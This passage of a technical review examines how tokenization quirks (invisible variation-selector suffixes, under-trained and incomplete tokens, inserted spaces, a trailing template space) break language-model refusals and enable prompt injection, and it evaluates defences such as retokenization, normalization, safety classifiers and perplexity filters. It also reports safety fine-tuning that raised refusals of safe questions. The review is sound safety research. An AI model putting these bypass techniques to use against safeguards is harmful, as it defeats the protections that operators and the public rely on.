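The same method worked for prompt injection. Each prompt contained a request to judge the mood of a text, followed by an injected instruction to classify another text as spam or not. With optimized selectors, all four models obeyed the injected instruction in all 50 cases. With random selectors, Vicuna did so in 56% of cases, Mistral in 38% and the two Llama models in none. The search directly raised the probability of the word "Spam", so the perfect score may show only that a long suffix can force a particular first word.

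To explain the attack, Gao and colleagues measured which parts of a prompt pushed the model towards refusing. In their example, the harmful phrase had a strong influence in the plain request but little after they added the suffix. They also found that the embeddings of altered and unaltered prompts form separate clusters, but this is weaker evidence because thousands of extra tokens would probably separate the clusters even if the attack failed.

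All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and no comparable results appear to exist for the frontier models of 2026. Invisible characters still reach newer systems, though. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler et al., 2026) used 121 of them to mark documents, so that an owner can later check whether someone trained a model on those documents. The marks survived six standard procedures for cleaning training data. Ten tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, recognized them, and the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out.

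### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Some ordinary-looking strings also produce unusual inputs. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a smaller body of text than the one they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's training text gets its own token, but the model has few chances to learn what that token means. The best-known example is the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". Anyone can enter such an under-trained token by typing the string.

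Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. Many models use separate tables for input and output embeddings. Training changes an input row only when its token occurs, apart from a general pull towards zero in some models, so a row of very small numbers is suspicious. For models with one shared table, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens that are known to be unused and look for other rows that point in nearly the same direction. With e for a token's row and u for the average, the distance is

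1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|),

which is zero when both point the same way.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, leaving out character fragments and tokens that no text can produce. They give the model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to output a normal token. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as under-trained.

"Fishing for Magikarp" typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. It found 20 such tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. The training data also affects the count. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B use the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed tokens and OLMo had 178. A likely reason is that GPT-NeoX's developers trained the model and its tokenizer on the same dataset.

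Byte tokens are another common source of untrained embeddings. UTF-8 never uses the bytes F5 to FF, so no text can produce the tokens for them. These tokens therefore receive no training on text, and only an attacker who can submit token IDs can use them.

These counts cover models up to 2024. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers still rarely identify such tokens. Land and Bartolo mention that attackers could use these tokens to get around a model's safeguards, but their tests measure only whether the model can output the token.

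### Half a character next to the wrong neighbour

Even well-trained tokens can fail in an unfamiliar combination. BPE merges bytes without regard to where characters begin and end, so some tokens contain only part of a character. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of these incomplete tokens. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that form valid text but almost never occur.

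One example is the Devanagari letter "ट" followed by the Chinese character "能". Their bytes are E0 A4 9F and E8 83 BD, but the tokenizer splits them into [E0 A4] and [9F E8 83 BD]. Many Devanagari letters begin with E0 A4, so the model needs the second token to identify the letter. In ordinary text, that token would nearly always continue in the same script. Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what the pair means, and it couldn't reproduce the first letter. When they put each character in separate tokens, it identified both.

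They built up to 100 such pairs for each of five models, using only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training. A pair counted as a failure only if the model couldn't repeat it under any of four prompts:

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same text as the first column, other tokenization |
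|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the better control because it uses exactly the same text. The pairs of complete tokens matched the incomplete ones in training, but their combinations may not have been equally strange. A non-canonical tokenization reduced the failures in four of the five models, even though the tokenizer never produces it. Jang and colleagues suspect that Command R's much larger vocabulary explains the exception, but they couldn't confirm this.

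Here the canonical tokenization causes the failure, so anyone can trigger it with ordinary text. Jang and colleagues suggest that someone could avoid an automated moderator by choosing a username the model cannot repeat. They did not test refusals, and the newest models they tested are from 2024.

### A space at the end of the template

The token for a single space is common, but it can have a large effect in the wrong place. Before a chat model receives a message, a program puts it into a template, a fixed frame that ends with a marker for the start of the reply. Lin, Brown and colleagues discovered by accident that one extra space after this marker could stop a model from refusing requests (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024).

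Lin and colleagues tested eight open models with 100 requests from AdvBench. The share of harmful responses rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna 7B, from 36% to 100% on Guanaco, from 8% to 62% on ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% on Mistral. The increase was much smaller on Falcon (73% to 84%) and MPT (15% to 21%). The share stayed at 0% on Llama 2 and rose from 0% to 3% on Llama 3, the newest model tested. They counted every response without a refusal phrase as harmful, and their manual check confirmed this in 74 of 80 cases.

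BPE usually joins a space to the word after it, so a separate space token occurs only in particular contexts. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a separate space was most often a number. With the extra space, many of the models began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, and then continued the list instead of refusing.

Llama 2 normally generates a space at the start of every reply, so it may have learned to refuse after a space. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before the responses for only one copy. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with the added space and 99% of the time on the other.

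An ordinary user can't carry out this attack, because the template adds its own text after the user's message. Lin and colleagues present it as a way to study models rather than as a practical threat. They also stress that many of the effective tokens are common in training data, so the context in which a model learned a token can matter more than how often the token appeared.

### Disguise, hidden optimization or poor training

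Look-alike letters and zero-width characters inside a word mainly disguise the request. The model still has to recover the message from unusual tokens, as it does with a misspelling. How much this weakens refusals is unclear. Sarabamoun reported success rates of about 55% for both kinds of edit on open chat models, but had no baseline with unaltered prompts.

A message could also consist entirely of invisible characters, but a model would have to know the code to read it. Li and colleagues show that a model trained on documents containing an invisible pattern can learn to continue it, though that doesn't mean an ordinary chat model can read one.

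The suffixes from Gao and colleagues, by contrast, leave every character of the request in place and carry no message. On Llama 3.1, random selectors had no effect and optimized ones succeeded 80% of the time. Both use the same rare byte tokens, so the choice of tokens matters more than their rarity on that model. On Vicuna and Mistral, random selectors alone raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, so the length or strangeness of the suffix may also contribute.

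This closely resembles the embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues, except that their attack can use any vectors and needs only a few extra positions. With variation selectors, an attacker on Llama 2 has fewer than 70 different embedding rows to choose from but can fill thousands of positions with them.

Under-trained tokens also resemble an embedding attack because the model has hardly learned to use their embeddings, so they may affect it much like arbitrary vectors. However, the attacker can only choose among fixed embeddings, typically a few hundred at most. The evidence is also about models failing to repeat text, which is very different from giving a useful answer to a request they should refuse.

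Poor training may also help the optimized suffixes succeed. The byte F3, which begins most variation selectors, otherwise occurs almost only in characters that ordinary text doesn't use, so its embedding may be poorly trained. Gao and colleagues did not test this. One could run the same search with an equally small set of common tokens and suffixes of the same length, and see whether the success rate drops.

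## Why understanding survives when refusal fails

The successful attacks on Llama 3 and GPT-4o damaged the models' refusals but not their answers, so confusion alone can't explain them. There are two main explanations for why refusal fails before understanding does. The training-coverage account is that the examples developers use to teach refusal aren't varied enough, and the remedy would be to train on more varied ones. The local-sensitivity account is that a small change to the input may shift the model's internal state too far, and the remedy would be to make the model react less to such changes.

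### The training-coverage account

The argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining text contains typing errors, badly scanned pages and oddly spaced words, so a model learns to recover words from unusual tokens.
2. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, nearly all of them clean text in canonical tokenization.
3. A trained behaviour becomes less reliable on inputs that differ from its training examples.

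If all three are true, there should be inputs that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. Tung-Ling Li, Yuhao Wu and Hongliang Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks make this argument for character-level edits in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. According to Steger and colleagues, Geh and colleagues argued much the same for non-canonical tokenizations.

For non-canonical tokenizations, the first premise also requires the model to apply what it learned from misspellings and similar text to token sequences that are almost entirely absent from its training data.

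The third premise is also not obvious. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on canonical prompts taught models to reply fluently to questions split into single letters. If answering carries over from canonical to non-canonical inputs, the account needs a reason why refusing doesn't. Refusal may depend on a narrower cue, such as one dangerous word, while an answer can draw on the whole request.

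### The local-sensitivity account and its bound

Steger and colleagues derive a square-root bound that expresses the local-sensitivity account mathematically. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A small constant would guarantee that a slightly altered prompt produces a similar output.

Their proof represents each token by its row selector, the list of zeros with a single 1 that GCG also uses. Replacing a token moves the 1, so two entries change by 1 each, and the distance between the old and new lists is √2. For k replacements the squared distances add up, which gives √(2k). The embedding matrix W can stretch this distance by at most its norm ‖W‖, and the rest of the model can stretch it by at most a constant C that depends on the other weights. Together,

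change in output ≤ √2 × ‖W‖ × C × √k.

Four times as many replacements therefore double the limit.

The bound covers a single-layer model whose embeddings stay within a fixed range. It also assumes that the activation functions, which transform numbers inside the layer, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. SwiGLU, the activation in the small model that Steger and colleagues trained, doesn't meet this condition. The proof includes the number of tokens in C, but the published theorem leaves it out, so the actual guarantee for a long prompt is weaker than the published one. The proof also doesn't cover most steps that split or merge tokens.

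Even a flawless version would be of little use for a deep model, because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 32 layers could triple a distance, the limit for the whole model would be 3³², or nearly 2 quadrillion, times the original change. A limit that loose would hold whether the model barely reacted to an edit or reacted drastically.

The bound also applies equally to understanding and refusal, so it can't explain why understanding survives when refusal fails. Explaining that requires a further assumption, for example that refusal depends on a narrow margin that a modest shift can reverse.

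### How a model puts a broken word back together

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at what happens after a split. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and cut them into two to five pieces, such as [ca, ts] for "cats". After each layer, they compared the internal state at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. They counted the word as recovered if the nearest row belonged to the original word.

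By layer 15 of 32, the model had recovered more than 80% of the split words, and it recovered 93% in at least one layer. When the researchers introduced a typing error instead, recovery in any single layer peaked at only about 40%, and the model recovered 66% of the words in at least one layer. The pieces of a misspelled word don't spell the original, so the model has to correct the spelling as well as join the pieces.

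Kaplan and colleagues describe two stages in how a model recovers a split word. First, the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, gathers information from the earlier pieces at the last one. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then supply the representation of the whole word. To test the second stage, the researchers removed the feed-forward updates that carried the whole word, in only about 5% of the layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect. They also split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly with no updates removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

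The result depends heavily on where the word is split. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compare two non-canonical tokenizations of "advanced". Llama 2 predicts nearly the same next tokens for [ad, vanced] as for the whole word, but for [advance, d] it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Across twelve models, Busigin and Pinter found that this reassembly happens in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. They also qualify the idea that the model looks a word up in an internal dictionary. When they gradually increased the relevant feed-forward output from zero to its normal level, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, which means a word can be partly reassembled.

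This is a problem for a simple version of the coverage account. If a model had fully restored a dangerous word in its early layers, its later layers would receive nearly the same signal as from clean text, and the model should refuse as usual. A partly restored word might be enough for the model to answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. Neither study tested refusals, and both mostly examined single words, so they make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

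### Inserting spaces until the refusal disappears

Li, Wu and Liu measure refusal at the first token of the reply. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Their refusal logit gap compares the best refusing token with the best complying one:

gap = highest score among "I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot" − highest score among "Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step".

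If "I" scores 21 and "Here" scores 14, the gap is 7, so "I" is about 1,100 times as likely as "Here". A positive gap suggests a refusal, though "I" can also begin "I can help with that".

The attack inserts spaces into words, as in "pen guin". A program tests possible positions, keeps the space that lowers the gap most, and repeats this until the gap is negative or it reaches a limit. Every letter of the request stays in place. The researchers used 50 HarmBench requests and five open models, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the replies of four of them:

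| Model | Requests with a positive gap | Gap turned negative | Replies at least partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 22 of 39 (56%) | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | Not reported | Not reported |

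The search targets the gap directly, so the high rates in the third column mostly show that the search works. The replies matter more than these rates. The paper's headline figure, that 48% of the flips produced harmful output, includes partial answers with significant caveats. Only 18% of the replies were fully harmful. The judge also read only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it could have missed refusals or harmful details that came later.

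The 48% also lacks a baseline, because a model can have a positive gap and still answer. In a separate test with 100 unaltered HarmBench requests, Mistral answered 48 and Llama 12. Some of Mistral's harmful replies after a flip would therefore probably have been harmful without it, but the effect on Llama is much harder to explain this way.

That test also showed that the gap predicts refusals very well for Llama but poorly for Qwen-2.5. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one, and guessing would score 50%. The result was 98% for Llama, 91% for Qwen-3, 80% for Mistral and 66% for Qwen-2.5.

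The judge put refusals, evasions and answers to a different question in one category, so the 52% of replies it labeled harmless may include many misunderstandings. In a small test, the five models recovered between 30% and 60% of 20 broken-up safety-related words. Gemma recovered the fewest, although the attack had flipped its gap on every request. Especially for Gemma, then, a flipped gap is weak evidence that the model understood the request and complied.

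### Which words and which edits matter

The four models Li, Wu and Liu tested were more sensitive to some single-letter changes than to others. In about 520,000 trials, they replaced each letter of their requests, one at a time, with nearly every other letter. Every replacement changed the tokenization, but only 13% (Llama) to 25% (Qwen-3) of them moved the gap by more than 1 point.

The result suggests that some positions are more sensitive than others, and the sensitive ones tended to lie in words that carry the dangerous meaning. However, between 35% and 63% of positions had at least one replacement that moved the gap by more than 1 point, so an attacker who can choose both the position and the letter has many options.

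In a second test, the researchers randomly altered one word per attempt, either a safety-related word or a neutral one, with up to 200 attempts on each of 200 requests. Changes to safety words succeeded more often than changes to neutral words on all six models, including one with 72 billion parameters. The success rates were 41% for safety words and 13% for neutral words on Llama, and 74% and 58% on Mistral.

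These rates count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is unreliable for garbled requests. When Gemini judged the content of the replies, safety words had the higher success rate on only four of the six models. The high success rate for neutral words on Mistral shows that an attack doesn't need to break the dangerous word itself.

A third test compared inserted spaces with eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens without splitting the safety words. On average, the Unicode changes moved the gap by 0.48 points and the spaces moved it by 1.07. This supports the idea that splitting words is especially damaging, but the test was run only on Qwen-3-4B. Both accounts are consistent with the difference, since a split word is less like the refusal examples and probably also shifts the internal state further.

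The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models with their base models to see whether pretraining alone produces the refusal signal. On 50 unaltered requests, three base models had average gaps of 1.6 to 2.6 points, and their instruction-tuned versions had gaps of 9.0 to 15.7, so most of the signal comes from later training. The signal could be fragile because the training examples were too clean or because any small shift can disturb it, and this result is consistent with both explanations.

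### A narrow balance in the late layers

Each layer of a model adds to its internal state, so researchers can estimate how much each layer contributes to the gap. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* reports that most layers push towards compliance, while a few in roughly the last 30% push towards refusal and outweigh the others. These estimates account for only 65% to 87% of the gap, because the effects of interactions between layers can't be neatly divided among individual layers.

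Such a balance could explain why refusal fails first. As an invented example, suppose the refusing layers add 40 points and the others subtract 30, leaving a gap of 10. If an altered word weakens the refusing layers by 30%, they add only 28 and the gap becomes −2. The model could still recognize most of the request, but its first token would change from refusal to compliance.

To locate the damage, the researchers ran a clean and an altered version of the same request. They copied the internal state at the last position from the clean run into the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs. In four of the five models, the copy that helped most came before the last 30% of layers: layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3, 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5, 14 of 32 in Llama and 9 of 32 in Mistral. In Gemma, it came at the very end. These results suggest that altered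 text already disturbs the signal in the middle of the model, though the late layers may produce the refusal.

The evidence for exact layers is weak. The experiment used only 20 requests per model, and the estimates are uncertain by 16 to 21 percentage points. The paper's more detailed results also don't fit the procedure. Copying the clean state into layers 25 to 28 of Llama restored less than 4% of the gap on average, even though few later layers remain to undo the copy. The researchers may have copied the states in the opposite direction for this analysis.

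### Looking for the missing examples, then adding them

One can partly check the coverage account's claim about training data. Li, Wu and Liu searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. Their scanner looked for digits in place of letters, inserted spaces and mixed capitals. On artificial test cases, it caught 99% to 100% of the digits and capitals. It also caught all prompts with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three.

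The researchers argue that this doesn't matter much because effective attacks use at least ten insertions, but the main example in their paper needed eight. The public datasets are also only a substitute for the private data used to train the five models. Still, the search makes the second premise of the coverage account more credible, because heavily broken-up prompts would have been easy to find.

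A stronger test is to add the missing examples. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful prompts with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples, and altered half of the harmful prompts in the same ways as the attack. They trained small additional weight matrices rather than the whole model, a method called LoRA. Then they attacked the models with up to 200 random alterations of each of 200 HarmBench requests, and counted refusals of 250 safe questions from XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive caution. These are the results before and after training:

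| Model | Attack success | Refusal of safe questions | Space insertion flips a harmful prompt | Space insertion flips a safe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 6.0% | 7.2% → 66.8% | 65% → 10% | 68% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 66.8% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% → 30.5% | 11.2% → 30.4% | 94% → 22% | 96% → 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% → 8.5% | 4.4% → 32.4% | 69% → 36% | 77% → 44% |
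| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% → 7.5% | 8.0% → 13.6% | 79% → 55% | 64% → 67% |

The last two columns count only prompts that the model initially tends to refuse. If the training had taught the models to recognize harmful requests in broken-up text, the rate for harmful prompts should have fallen while the rate for safe ones stayed about the same. On Llama, Gemma and Mistral, both rates fell sharply. These models had become more likely to refuse in general. Qwen-3 came closest to a selective fix, but the attack still succeeded almost as often as before.

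The paper concludes that the training reduced attack success on Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but on Mistral it fell by only 4.5 points, which is less than the disagreement between judges. When three automatic judges labelled replies from several versions of Llama, all three agreed on 71% of 180 usable replies. For one version, the success rate was 24% according to one judge and 42% according to another. The ranking of the versions varied less between judges, but no human checked the labels.

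A control experiment further weakens the case for the coverage account. Training Llama on the same amount of data with unaltered harmful prompts reduced the rate at which added spaces made it comply with harmful prompts it had refused by 49 points, compared with 55 points when the training prompts were altered. In both cases, Llama's refusal rate on safe questions rose to about 67%. Most of the apparent protection on Llama therefore came from extra refusal training, whether or not the prompts were altered.

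They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It avoided the general rise in refusals but did not reliably stop the attack. On Mistral, the attack's success rate fell from 35% to 28% in the main run, and four runs with less data gave rates between 20% and 37%. Larger sets of training pairs didn't help Llama or Qwen-2.5.

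Li, Wu and Liu conclude that the missing examples are necessary but not sufficient for a repair. Their results support the claim that the examples are not sufficient, at least for LoRA training on this scale, but don't establish that they are necessary. The experiment was also a somewhat unfair test of the coverage account, because the researchers describe altering only the harmful prompts. Training that pairs broken-up text only with refusals doesn't teach a model which broken-up requests it should answer.

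### Training data also changes sensitivity

Steger and colleagues provide evidence against the strongest form of the local-sensitivity account, which holds that small changes to the input move a model's internal states too far regardless of its training data. They gave Llama-1b random tokenizations of 1,000 common English words and measured how far the internal states were from those for the canonical tokenizations. Fine-tuning on canonical text did not reduce these distances, but fine-tuning on random tokenizations did, especially in the deeper layers. The same kind of training had also greatly improved the model's worst-case accuracy on spelling questions.

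In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and gave Llama-8b five solved spelling questions before the one it had to answer. They searched for the most harmful tokenization of that last question. Accuracy was 18.8% when the solved examples were tokenized canonically and between 45% and 51% when they were tokenized randomly. The constant in the Lipschitz bound depends on the weights, which were the same in every case, so the bound can't explain this improvement. Examples of unusual text seem to help a model even when they appear only in the prompt.

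These results favour the coverage account, but they come from harmless spelling questions, where the right answer is the same under every tokenization and the training examples reflected that. The fine-tuning results on refusals favour the other account, subject to the caveat about altered harmless prompts. Most of the remaining findings, including the damage from split words and the narrow balance in the late layers, fit both accounts.

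The two accounts may well describe parts of one process. Refusal examples with unaltered text could teach a model to refuse in response to the strong signal from an intact word. A split or misspelled word would then produce a signal too weak to trigger refusal but strong enough for the model to answer. This would explain why refusal fails first, even if the model isn't unusually sensitive to altered text in general.

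A better test would train two models to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. One would train on harmful and harmless prompts altered in the same ways, and the other on clean versions of those prompts. The researchers would then attack both models with a kind of alteration that neither had seen. If only the model trained on altered prompts refused the harmful requests and still answered the harmless ones, the main cause of the refusal failures would probably be a lack of altered examples in training. If that model had learned to handle only the alterations in its training, it could still understand harmful prompts altered in new ways but fail to refuse them.

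## What re-encoding, normalization and training remove

A service can alter a prompt before the model receives it, which requires no training. The simplest such step is retokenization, in which the service decodes the tokens to text and encodes the text again. If someone sends any tokenization v of the string x, then dec(v) = x, and therefore

enc(dec(v)) = enc(x).

With the toy tokenizer, [h, ug, s] and [h, u, g, s] both decode to "hugs", which re-encodes to [hug, s]. An interface that accepts only strings has the same effect, because the service runs the tokenizer itself. Both leave the attacker with only the canonical member of T(x).

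Character-level edits survive both measures because they are part of the string. Retokenizing the misspelling "hubs" produces the same four tokens, [h, u, b, s]. Invisible and look-alike characters also remain unchanged because the decoder reproduces them.

### Different IDs for the same text

Geh and colleagues say that retokenization solves the problem completely if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that strings and token sequences correspond one to one. Real tokenizers are not bijective. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

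Retokenization doesn't require a bijective tokenizer, which would give each string only one tokenization. If two token IDs both decode to "q", the encoder returns the same one whichever the attacker sent, because it receives only the string. This discards the original IDs, which the attack depends on. Duplicate IDs matter more to a service that checks inputs without re-encoding them. Its check has to compare the IDs, because comparing only token boundaries would accept both versions of "q".

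Most of the pairs are probably not true duplicates. When software decodes a token that holds only part of a character, it usually prints the replacement symbol "�", and n tokens that all print as this symbol form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In Llama 3, 787 such tokens would account for 309,291 pairs and leave 571. In OLMo 2, 494 would account for 121,771 and leave 224. In Gemma 2, 129 would account for 8,256 and leave 125, which is close to the 128 characters of ASCII, the basic English character set. Many of those characters may have both an ordinary token and a byte token. These token counts are inferred from the totals, and only checking the vocabularies could confirm them, but they are plausible, since Jang and colleagues found 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1.

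The bytes C3 and E0 both print as "�" on their own, but they begin different characters. Decoding each token separately would lose this difference and damage ordinary text in many languages, so a server must decode the whole sequence at once. If the bytes still don't form valid text, the server can reject the input or keep the replacement symbols. Keeping them changes the text, but the model still receives a sequence that the tokenizer produced.

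### Tokens that bypass the re-encoding

A model can still generate non-canonical sequences such as [t, he] after its prompt has been retokenized. If the service stores the conversation as text, it will encode "the" canonically at the next turn, but the model will generate the rest of the current reply with the non-canonical tokens in its context. Re-encoding after every new token would be slow, because each correction changes tokens that the model has already processed. A program could instead block any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. With the toy tokenizer, it would never allow "ug" after "h", because the tokenizer always merges them. An attacker probably has little control over how a model splits its own words, so this gap is less serious than letting users choose the tokens.

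A service that accepts token IDs for fine-tuning or embedding jobs can still retokenize the input to its chat model. With open weights, whoever runs the model also runs the tokenizer and can skip retokenization.

If a service screens prompts with a separate classifier, the classifier needs the re-encoded text too. Geh and colleagues tested Meta's LlamaGuard with the tokenizations their search had found for Llama 3. It missed 16.2% of the AdvBench requests, up from 3.3% in canonical form, and 55.6% of the MasterKey requests, up from 33.3%. Google's ShieldGemma missed 53.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 63.3% with the tokenizations found for Gemma 2. The search had targeted only the chat models, so a search aimed at the classifiers might have made them miss more requests.

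### Normalizing characters

Unicode normalization converts different encodings of the same text into one. Its NFC form joins a letter and a combining accent into a single character if Unicode has one, so both versions of "é" become the UTF-8 bytes C3 A9. The NFKC form also replaces many stylistic variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary characters. Neither form turns a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one or removes a zero-width space, so a service needs further rules for those.

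| Step | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in legitimate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | Non-canonical tokenizations | All character edits | None |
| NFC | Alternative encodings of accented letters | Look-alike letters, most invisible characters, misspellings | Very little |
| NFKC | Also full-width and many decorative letters | The same | "10²" becomes "102" |
| Deleting invisible characters | Zero-width characters, variation selectors, direction controls | Look-alike letters, visible edits | Breaks some emoji, Persian spellings and text that mixes Arabic with English |
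| Replacing look-alike letters | Cyrillic letters in English words | Misspellings, inserted spaces | Damages Russian text if applied everywhere |
| Spelling repair | Many misspellings | Errors that form another real word | Changes names, code and dialect |

Narrower rules damage less legitimate text. Thousands of variation selectors in a row serve no purpose in ordinary text, so a service can delete long runs of them and keep the single selector after an emoji. This would remove the invisible suffixes that Gao and colleagues optimized. A service can also replace Cyrillic letters only in words that mix alphabets, which would correct "penguin" spelled with a Cyrillic "e" without changing Russian text. However, this rule would miss "cocoa" written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

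### Repairing words

Visible edits are harder to undo because a program has to guess what the writer meant. It may correct "pegnuin" to "penguin", but it has no obvious reason to change "bean" to "bear". *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* reports how often cleaning up the text restored a refusal after an alteration had removed it:

| Model | Digits in place of letters | Changed capitals | Spaces inside words | Combined |
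|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (at most 3 cases) | 100% | 0% (at most 3 cases) | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33% (at most 3 cases) | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |

The clean-up restored between 60% and 100% of refusals after digit substitutions and changes in capitalization. For spaces inside words, it restored none on four of the five models, though the figure for Llama is based on at most three cases.

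A fixed table can turn digits back into letters, and lower-casing removes all changes to capitals, but both steps also alter ordinary text. A rule that always replaces "3" with "e" turns "mp3" into "mpe", and lower-casing makes "US" the same as "us". Spaces are harder to repair because a program has to decide which ones belong. It could delete them all and look for the most likely way to divide the letters into words, but "to get her" and "together" are identical once the spaces are removed. Human readers can usually tell which is meant from the surrounding sentence, so a repair program would need to use that context too.

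Another language model can normalize a prompt by rewriting it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts before passing them to the target model. They consider the method promising against optimized suffixes, but warn that it can make answers worse. They limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which is too short for many legitimate requests.

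### Reasoning first, or asking a classifier

A model that reasons before it answers can repair altered text itself. Li, Wu and Liu attacked Qwen-3-4B with altered versions of 200 requests. Letting the model reason first reduced the attack's success rate from 5.5% to 1.5% (from 11 requests to 3). They examined 154 reasoning traces and found explicit safety reasoning in 99% of the refusals. The model typically reconstructed the broken words before it refused.

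The benefit did not extend to every model. The researchers tested two models without built-in reasoning on 50 altered prompts, adding an instruction to analyse the request first. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Such an instruction may not be enough for a model that hasn't learned to use the analysis.

A separate classifier had a larger effect. Li, Wu and Liu put Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, in front of two chat models and allowed up to 200 random alterations of each request. They compared it on Llama with Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt:

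| Set-up | Attack success | Refusal of safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| With Self-Reminder | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B alone | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 7.0% | 12.0% |

On both models, the classifier added only two refusals among 250 safe questions. It flagged about 95% of the altered harmful inputs, so an attacker with 200 attempts at a request would still get about ten past it on average. The chat model must have refused or misunderstood most of the inputs that got through. The alterations were random, and an attacker who searched for ones the classifier misses would probably do better. The classifier is about as large as the models it protects, so running it adds substantial computation.

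### Filtering strange text

Instead of repairing strange text, a service can reject it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | tokens before it)).

Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The filter caught at least 99% of prompts with a GCG suffix on each of five models. They also checked the text in windows of ten tokens, because a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. For example, if 100 ordinary tokens average a log-perplexity of 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 9, the whole prompt averages only 4, but a window inside the suffix still scores 9.

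On average, the ordinary filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless prompts and the windowed one 8.9%. When attackers included perplexity in the search with a small weight, their suffixes almost always passed the ordinary filter but passed the windowed one only about 20% of the time. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's average success rate from 32% to 52% and its pass rate on the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

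A perplexity filter that examines token IDs would probably flag many non-canonical tokenizations too. When Steger and colleagues split one token in ten, the perplexity of a small model trained on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 98.1. But the round-trip test detects these inputs exactly, without a threshold. No such test exists for misspellings, and a strict perplexity limit could penalize people who type badly.

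### Random changes and majority votes

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. The service refuses if most of the answers are refusals. An optimized suffix usually depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so small changes can break it.

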